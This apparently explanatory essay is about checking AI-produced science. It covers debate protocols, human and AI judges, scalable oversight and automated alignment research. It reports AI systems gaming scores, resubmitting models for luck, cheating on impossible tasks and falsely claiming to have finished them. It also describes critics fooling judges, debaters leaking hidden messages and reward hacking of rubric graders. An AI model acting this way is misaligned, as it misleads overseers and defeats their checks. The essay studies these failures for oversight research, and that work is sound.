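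AI models also did most of the scoring, and a person checked the scoring of detections for only one paper. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) points out that a program can catch a planted error such as a flipped sign by algebra, without understanding any physics. He suggests planting errors that are mathematically consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula used outside the conditions where it holds. He adds that finding an error is easier for a system that knows there is one. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided giving this hint, since their short prompt asked only for a referee report. They didn't plant faults such as missing controls, so the results don't show whether an AI reviewer would have thought of the warehouse.

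### Critics that decline to decide

A critic can avoid every false discovery by accepting nothing. The usual measure, the *false discovery rate*, is the share of accepted claims that are false. If a system accepts no claims, the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

*Propose, Critique, Falsify* is a benchmark for groups of AI agents that propose claims, criticise them and try to refute them. It covers biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. Across five models, adding critics made the systems miss many more true claims, largely because they answered "uncertain" instead of risking a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, whereas GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, and 75% of the claims it accepted were false. When models repeatedly refined their own work without a separate critic, the false discovery rate rose for every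 model.

AI checkers should answer "uncertain" when the evidence is missing, but some don't do so often enough. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 molecular biology claims that expert curators had accepted or rejected. The model agreed with the curators on 60% of the claims when it read one relevant abstract, but on only 52% when it read five abstracts from a search. It rejected too many true claims because it treated a lack of explicit support as evidence against them. Agreement rose to about 78% when an agent kept searching and recorded the evidence for and against each claim.

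A score for an AI critic needs to include at least the share of true claims it accepts, the share of false claims it accepts, and the share of claims it leaves undecided.

### How a debate works

A critic may be wrong or dishonest, so someone has to check its objections too. Debate gives this job to a second AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the basic procedure:

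1. Two AIs receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which each can attack what the other has said.
3. A judge, who may know much less than either of them, reads the exchange and picks the one who gave the most true and useful information.
4. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each of them for exposing the other's mistakes.

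The proposal depends on the hope that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose one AI, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than there are. A judge can't count them, but can ask Alice how many lie in each half of the range. The judge can check that her two numbers add up to 78,499, so at least one must be wrong. The other AI, Bob, chooses a half where she is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits a single number remains, and the judge can refute Alice's claim by testing whether that number is prime.

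A debate about the bus passes could narrow in a similar way. Alice says the passes created the jobs. Bob replies that a new warehouse did. Alice answers that the warehouse opened after employment had risen, and Bob says its first payroll is dated two months earlier. The judge now only has to check the date of that payroll.

In a debate, the AIs pursue one line of argument and leave the rest unexamined. This saves the judge time, but it works only if both AIs choose their best arguments. If one AI never thinks of an important argument, the judge will not hear it.

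### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists can prove some of this if they replace the human judge with a fast, error-free program. Alone, such a program can solve only fairly easy problems. If an AI gives it a solution to check, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as a large sudoku. Irving and colleagues observed that a debate between two perfect players lets the same program settle every problem in a much larger class called PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which side wins from a given Go position when the number of moves is limited. A beginner can't analyse the position, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

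The judge may have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple steps, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits (yes-or-no digits) to learn which step Bob named and three more for that step's inputs and output. The total of 23 bits would rise to only 33 for a billion steps. Alice still has to write out the whole calculation, and Bob has to search it.

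These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes some of these assumptions. In its protocols, the honest AI needs little more computing power than solving the problem would take, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. For example, a person might read a few sentences of a contract of any length. One version allows human judgements to vary at random. That version's main theorem has a Lean proof, though Lean can't check whether real judges and AIs fit the assumptions.

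### When only an experiment can settle the dispute

All of these protocols end with something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that someone has flipped but never shown to anyone. Two AIs could argue about it indefinitely without helping the judge, who has no way to check the result.

Many scientific disputes depend on facts that nobody has established. For example, two AIs might narrow an argument about a new drug to whether it blocks a particular enzyme. If nobody has tested this, the AI that is right has no better evidence than its opponent. The debate is still useful because it identifies a decisive experiment. The verdict then depends on the laboratory work, including the controls and instruments.

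The theory can include such measurements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of the 2023 protocol in which the judge can consult an outside source, such as a sensor, at the disputed step. The source's answers may vary, so the judge averages many independent samples. The paper's formula requires at least 19 million samples, even for calculations where small errors matter least. Researchers choose constants like this to make a proof work, and a practical design could probably use far fewer samples. But the judge could not get millions of samples from clinical trials, as it could from a sensor.

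The theory also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the right source. A miscalibrated sensor violates that assumption no matter how many readings it supplies.

When no measurement is available, a judge can at least avoid false confidence by giving a probability instead of just naming a winner, as human judges did in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). If the debaters can't produce evidence about the warehouse, a sensible judge's probability ends up near where it started.

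### Flaws that nobody can find

An AI debater can refute a false argument only if it can find the flaw. Suppose Alice divides a false argument into 100 difficult steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but if he has to name the faulty step, he has a 1% chance of guessing it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had arisen unintentionally in debate experiments.

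The 2023 protocols avoid the problem by making Alice write out her argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge, which can make the argument extremely long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes that Bob estimate the probability that each step is true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a step where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low.

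In the example, Bob could give every step a probability of 99%, which is consistent with one error among the 100. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can't reliably show that any of his numbers is wrong, and she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing power than she does.

Some correct arguments also lose. If a correct conclusion depends on all 100 steps, Bob's small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in its steps' probabilities do not change the conclusion much. Three separate lines of evidence for a drug's effect might meet this condition, but a long chain of uncertain inferences would not. The restriction seems reasonable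 because most scientists would also trust the three lines of evidence more, but the protocol will reject some unusual discoveries that are correct.

The paper's own history shows how long a flaw can stay hidden. The first version, from June 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the mistake, and became coauthors of the corrected version, which appeared in July 2026.

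*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second AI and has one AI prove its answer to a judge through a series of questions. Like the debate protocols, it depends on human judgements or other outside information for whatever a computer can't calculate.

### Debates before AI judges

Experiments show how far real models are from the perfect players the theorems assume. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, a second copy of it said whether it agreed and why, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions after hearing only from the proposer, which is called *consultancy*.

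The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the problem itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge did its own check: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
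| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt, mainly because consultancy then worked better.

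Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two critic-judge pairs with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also did less of their own checking after the critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points.

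Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time without them. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. Elasky and colleagues let the critic give its honest assessment, so much of the gain may come from a good second opinion. A critic that tried to mislead the judge would be a harder test.

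### Human judges and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran this harder test by having one debater in every pair defend a false statement. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in debates about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Across several versions of the experiment, 507 people chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again.

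The share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who judged a debate alone, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard from only one AI.

The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so its members would have improved to about 50% by guessing at random. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, which is too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when they are combined with the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, since about 61% of all these readers were right after reading. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, so confidence was informative but too high.

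AI judges gave mixed results on the same material. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Using several judges helped more when the judges were people than when they were AIs. When the researchers combined people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Seven AI judges did no better than three. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, perhaps because different models share fewer errors.

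### Why the results differ

AI judges gained up to 16 points from debate in one of these studies and often gained nothing in the other. Differences in the task explain part of this gap. A judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through the example that supposedly breaks it, but can't check either of two conflicting accounts of American aviation policy in the 1970s from the transcript. The debaters' roles also differed. Elasky's critic could agree with a correct answer, while one of Carro's debaters always had to argue for a falsehood.

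People and AIs judged the same topics in Carro's experiment, so the gap between them needs another explanation, probably what they knew beforehand. Most of the AI judges already chose the true statement about 85% of the time or more, so debate could mislead them but had little room to improve their accuracy. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to start from false beliefs, which lowered average accuracy to about 50%. Debate then improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, but did not help Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since some weaker AI models corrected their judgements. However, these models were also told to answer from the assigned belief, so the test may partly measure how closely they followed that instruction.

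Earlier experiments fit this explanation. According to Carro and colleagues, AI judges benefited from debate when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge had not seen. A scientist without time to read 200 pages of data and code is in a similar position. Debate may help most in such cases, provided that the judge can look up what the debaters quote.

### Training with debate

Debate is mainly a proposal for training AIs, and a model can learn its judge's weaknesses during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

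Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the extra two points because, in a field with no answer key, developers couldn't see accuracy falling and wouldn't know when to stop training.

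Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's statements. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. A 150-word limit prevented this, but 150 words may be too few to explain why an instrument gives misleading readings.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had a worse outcome. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells's team had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

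Kenton and colleagues also found that an extra round, in which the first AI answers the critic, made up for a weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from extra rounds, but their models had not been trained against the judge. A reply may help only once the critic has learned to make misleading objections.

### Correct verdicts with side effects

A debate can lead the judge to the right verdict and still mislead them about something else. Holland and colleagues examine this possibility mathematically rather than with an experiment, so their result doesn't conflict with the studies of accuracy. In one of their examples, an AI argues in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It can win honestly with true evidence of damage, but choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but may also blame the maintenance crew, although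 nobody debated that question.

In their model, an AI reports a probability at each step and shifts it slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden message. If the shifts are small enough, the opponent can't prove that any single report is wrong, and the AI's chance of winning hardly changes. The amount of information leaked is proportional to the number of steps and to the square of the shift. With the smallest shifts, leaking much information would take millions of steps. A persuasive AI writing ordinary English might leak information much faster, but the model doesn't cover that case.

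Holland and colleagues suggest letting the opponent challenge a run of reports together. A bias too small to detect in one report shows up in the average of many, so checking 100 steps at once can reveal a bias a tenth as large. In their model, an honest AI with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time under this rule, while an AI whose bias is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to collect evidence on every step in the run, not just one, which uses up some of the time debate was supposed to save.

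## Oversight when the AI knows more than its checkers

A judge in a debate still has to check the last disputed point, and an expert panel still has to follow the argument. Both may fail with *superhuman science*, meaning research whose results human experts could not have produced and may be unable to assess by reading. Other verification routes may hold up better. Four questions help to predict which:

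1. Must the checker understand the claim?
2. Does the check cost more as the AI becomes more capable?
3. Are the check's errors independent of the AI's?
4. Can the AI learn to pass the check without being right?

No study has measured the answers for every route. The table gives judgements based on how each route works.

| Route | Must the checker understand the claim? | Does the cost rise? | Are its errors independent? | Can the AI pass without being right? |
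|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Only the formal statement | Little | Yes | Only through a kernel bug or a wrong statement |
| Consistency check | Enough to know what it implies | Little | Not where accepted knowledge is wrong | Yes, unless the requirements are very strict |
| Experiment | Only the prediction | Only if effects get subtler | Yes, if the AI doesn't read the instrument | Rarely, unless it can study the test |
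| Reproduction and robustness check | Only the analysis | Little | No, because the data are the same | Yes |
| Replication | Only the prediction | Only if effects get subtler | Partly, since new data can share a bias | Rarely, if the data are new |
| Expert panel | Yes | Steeply | Partly | Yes |
| Adversarial review and debate | Only the disputed point | Slowly, if the dispute narrows | Not if author and critic are similar models | Yes, if no critic can find the flaw |

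A proof assistant applies the same rules to a ten-line proof as to a 17-million-line one, so a person can rely on a proof that nobody could follow. But the person still has to read the statement being proved. If an AI invents its own concepts, their definitions could become long and strange, and reading them would be the hard part.

Consistency checks take little effort, but a capable AI knows the published facts at least as well as the checker and can make a false claim fit all of them. Most claims face less strict requirements than the gluon formula did. Consistency checks also rely on the same accepted knowledge as the AI. If a textbook is wrong, they will pass claims that repeat its mistake and reject correct claims that contradict it.

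An experimental measurement takes the same work whoever proposed it. Better AI could still increase the number of measurements needed by predicting subtler effects, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many. An AI whose claim is wrong would usually need many rounds of feedback to learn the test's weaknesses and pass.

AI agents can rerun an analysis, or variations of it, for a few dollars. But an AI that can run a thousand analyses can also run the usual robustness checks on each one, then report a false result that happens to pass them. Replicating the result on data collected later is safer, though whatever biased the first dataset may also bias the next.

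Expert panels are the most vulnerable when an AI knows more than its checkers. The members need more time as the arguments get harder, and eventually more time doesn't help. Debate postpones this problem because the judge has to understand only one disputed point. Elasky and colleagues found that debate works when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the critic's claims.

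Proof assistants, experiments and replication seem most likely to remain useful when an AI knows more than its checkers. Each tests only a formal statement or a prediction. Testing an AI's explanation still takes someone who understands it.

### Three claims beyond human expertise

Suppose an AI designs a protein to bind a tumour-cell target that every human team has failed to hit. The AI's reasoning fills 400 pages that no biochemist can follow, but a laboratory can test whether the protein binds without reading them. It should first compare the sequence with known toxins, which takes minutes, and then measure binding with the usual controls, as two firms did for Claude's binders. If the protein binds, a second laboratory should repeat the measurement with a different kind of instrument and test the protein against unrelated molecules. The next steps are to test its function in cells and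 then its safety. Experts still have to decide whether the benefit to patients would justify the risks, but they can do this from the measurements.

The second claim is a new theory of gravity that differs from existing theories only at energies no affordable collider could reach. Physicists should first ask the AI for a cheaper test, perhaps a search for a faint pattern in data that astronomers already have. An AI that understands the theory better than anyone else may be best placed to find one. If it can't, physicists should check that the theory passes the tests that existing theories have passed. A proof assistant can then check the derivations while a person reads the assumptions.

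The theory would gain real support if it predicted a known number that no current theory explains, but such matches can be luck. In 1951 the physicist Friedrich Lenz noted that 6π⁵ is 1836.12, which matched the best value then available for the proton's mass divided by the electron's. Later measurements gave 1836.15. An AI that tries a million formulas will find many coincidences like this one, so physicists would need a log of everything it tried. Debate and an expert panel come last, to find hidden assumptions and judge whether the theory deserves more work. After all this, physicists might know that the theory is coherent and fits past measurements, but they still would not know whether it is true.

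The third claim is an AI's prediction that paying a grant to the parents of every newborn will raise the children's earnings at age 40 by 6%. The government should register this prediction before anyone can revise it, along with predictions about school attendance at 6 and earnings at 25, and then pay the grant in districts chosen by lottery. While they wait for the results, economists can test the claim on older programmes, preferably using paper archives that were never online and so can't have been in the AI's training data. Robustness checks and a debate can then test the assumptions that link early results to later ones.

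None of this replaces the 40-year result, because early results can mislead in either direction. In the Perry Preschool experiment, which began in Michigan in the 1960s, the children's IQ gains faded within a few years, yet they earned more as adults. A lottery among districts also can't show what happens when a whole country receives the grant, since wages for skilled work might fall if many more people had the skills. An expert panel would have to advise the government on whether to act before the evidence is complete.

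### Judging the output and judging the process

When people can't assess a claim directly, they can still ask how reliable its source is. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith separates judging an output from judging the process that made it. A reader could judge a string theory textbook by working through the physics, or by looking at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how reviewers checked it.

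Most real judgements combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent a story that good. A superintelligent suspect could, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a coherent 400-page argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion if its author could write an equally coherent one for the opposite conclusion.

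One way to judge an AI's process is to test it where the answers are available. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 predictions, and a laboratory tests 50 of them chosen at random. If 45 are right, the AI is probably right about 78% to 97% of all 1,000. Checkers could not get this direct estimate of the AI's accuracy by reading alone.

The estimate doesn't automatically extend to claims that nobody can test. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on physics problems of difficulty 1 and checking whether it does well at difficulty 2, as evidence of how it would do at difficulty 3, where people can't check the answers. He also hopes that researchers will learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings. Both kinds of evidence could fail if the AI deliberately misled the people testing it. Even an honest AI's record may not transfer. For example, a good record on one-year economic forecasts is weak evidence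 that the AI's 40-year forecasts are accurate, because they depend on different things.

### The argument for undetected errors

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have thought hardest about this problem. Many AI companies hope that agents will do much of this research, with each generation of AI helping to show that the next is safe. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this plan could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong.

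Their argument assumes that the agents are not *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a model's behaviour in a test implies about its behaviour in the world. Another is combining many uncertain results into one overall probability. People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why an AI's mistakes would be harder to find:

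1. *Optimisation pressure.* Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.
2. *Unfamiliar mistakes.* An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer may not look for it.
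3. *Arguments that people can't evaluate.* The solution for a superintelligent AI may depend on concepts that humans don't have.
4. *Correlated errors.* Agents that share weights, data and training are likely to make the same mistakes.

The full paper adds that agents can produce far more research than people have time to review.

Correlated errors can make a safety assessment wrong even when each paper states its uncertainty correctly. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

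Other sciences have usually recovered from shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because a company could release a dangerous AI before anyone found the error in its safety assessment. The risk is milder for the child grant, where a government would spend the money decades before learning whether the prediction was right, and milder still for a wrong protein design, which would waste a few weeks.

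The paper makes a good case that undetected errors are likely, but it can't establish how common they are. It cites company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of samples, but people caught those errors. To measure the undetected errors, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts research that experts can mark, or having agents redo finished projects that are too recent to be in their training data.

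They also doubt that current scalable oversight methods would solve the problem. Splitting a hard question into smaller ones still leaves some that need judgement, and debate has no good way to combine probabilities whose errors are correlated. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes with the gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees. They set language models against each other in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Their results suggest that oversight generally becomes less likely to succeed as the gap grows, although this varied widely by game. In the debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. The games were simple and the models deceived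 because they were instructed to, so the exact success rates probably don't apply to scientific review.

### The case for beginning with empirical work

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research well enough to start automating it. He sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some work only by whether a number went up. In normal science, researchers also ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing, and often fail to agree.

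Carlsmith puts many alignment experiments in the middle group, alongside biology and most of physics, where people have a good record of recognising sound work. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of computers. He considers theoretical physics without testable predictions and economics without controlled experiments harder to judge, which is consistent with the difficulties over the gravity theory and the child grant.

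Automated empirical research could then improve the methods for judging other kinds of research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. If one method of oversight worked much better than others in these tests, researchers would have some reason to use it on questions without known answers.

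Carlsmith aims for AI research that matches the best human experts' work, which is easier to assess than superhuman work. Even at that level, the two sides disagree about how much protection comes from experiments. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that look clear-cut contain many small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Carlsmith accepts that turning experiments into an overall safety case takes conceptual judgement. His argument supports starting with empirical research, but it doesn't show that people could trust a final assessment put together by agents.

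### A first test: one number to improve

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested how far AI agents get when success is measurable. The agents worked on a problem that resembles people supervising a smarter AI. A small, weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. If those two get 60% and 80% of answers right, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

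Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents could score unlimited attempts on the test data, so some of the improvement may come from keeping lucky results.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the gains the agents made on chat data carried over only partly to mathematics and coding. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the margin of error. The team tried only one idea and used a simple way of scoring, so a better attempt might produce a larger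 gain.

The agents also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not predicted. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it did not use the weak model. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries. But some shortcuts on mathematics and coding also worked on the harder problems meant to expose them, because those problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

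Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checked them in much less time than it would have taken to invent them. They expect the methods to become harder to follow and check if developers reward only results, and warn of an "alien science" that improves scores without adding to anyone's understanding.

### A second test: ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider task with stronger safeguards. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open models. Each fault had three to five public benchmarks, and the agents had to improve on all of them to score above zero. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden and also used Petri, a tool in which an AI invents situations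 that might bring out the fault and then judges the model's response.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults and in almost all of the Petri audits, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over. This is evidence that several different measures are harder to satisfy by accident than one. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits, so it may miss the same problems as the Claude agents whose work it tested.

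The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six researchers closed 20% on average. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

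A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not hold for agents that are.

The researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed general abilities, but their check on following instructions had only 200 questions, so it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer version of the report, shows that scores on this test fell for all ten faults, by as much as 12 points. Any one of these drops could have been chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. The models probably did become worse at following instructions, even though they all passed the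 check.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. This experiment comes closest to a weaker AI aligning a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the Petri scores used as the final measure, so 65% may overstate how much safer the model became in other situations.

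Both experiments show that agents can do useful research when someone has already decided what to measure. They provide much less evidence about research where the problem is choosing the measure. In the August experiment, starting agents with a human researcher's idea made no difference, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published in October, found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Its agents were creating benchmarks, while the August agents were trying to score well on existing ones. The paper also found that current agents are not good enough at locating where an AI has gamed its task. People may therefore have to keep designing and guarding the measures after agents take over the work of improving scores on them.

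### When the check becomes the reward

A check can also help train an AI. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A proof assistant is an excellent source of rewards because false proofs earn no reward, and Ding and colleagues list several theorem provers that use one this way. Experiments also give trustworthy rewards, but they are slow. A laboratory might need weeks to test a thousand proteins, while an AI grader can mark a thousand written answers in minutes. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use AI graders in fields without a proof checker, even though a grader's approval is only a proxy for truth.

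In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what this does to answers in medicine and science. They trained a small model to satisfy a checklist for each question, with another model deciding which items an answer met. During training, they had three stronger models check the same answers against the items for which the small model had just begun to earn credit. The table shows how often all three marked the item as unmet.

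| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker grader, the reward kept rising after the stronger models' scores had levelled off, and on a separate medical benchmark the model lost a quarter of its gains by the end of training. The weaker grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement or only implied a point. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

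A stronger grader did not make up for a poor checklist. After a model was trained with the stronger grader, AI judges using the checklist preferred its new answers, while judges without the checklist preferred its earlier ones. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The checklists mostly gave credit for including things, and no item deducted marks for anything undesirable. Because all the judges were AI models, the study can't show exactly how much worse the answers were. An AI scientist trained on a checklist for good papers could likewise learn to add every expected control and caveat while its conclusions became less reliable.

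A more capable AI may make the problem worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on mistaken rewards, cites experiments in which stronger optimisation and more capable models widened the gap between the reward and what developers wanted. A grader that is good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for a more capable successor.

Developers can protect themselves by keeping their most reliable check out of training and using it only for audits. A company could reward a protein-design AI for good scores on a computer model, then send a random sample of its designs to a laboratory every month and keep the results out of later training. If the scores kept rising but the share of designs that bound their targets did not, the company would know that training had started to exploit the computer model. Audits would take much longer in some other cases, and the first full audit for the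 child grant would not arrive for 40 years.
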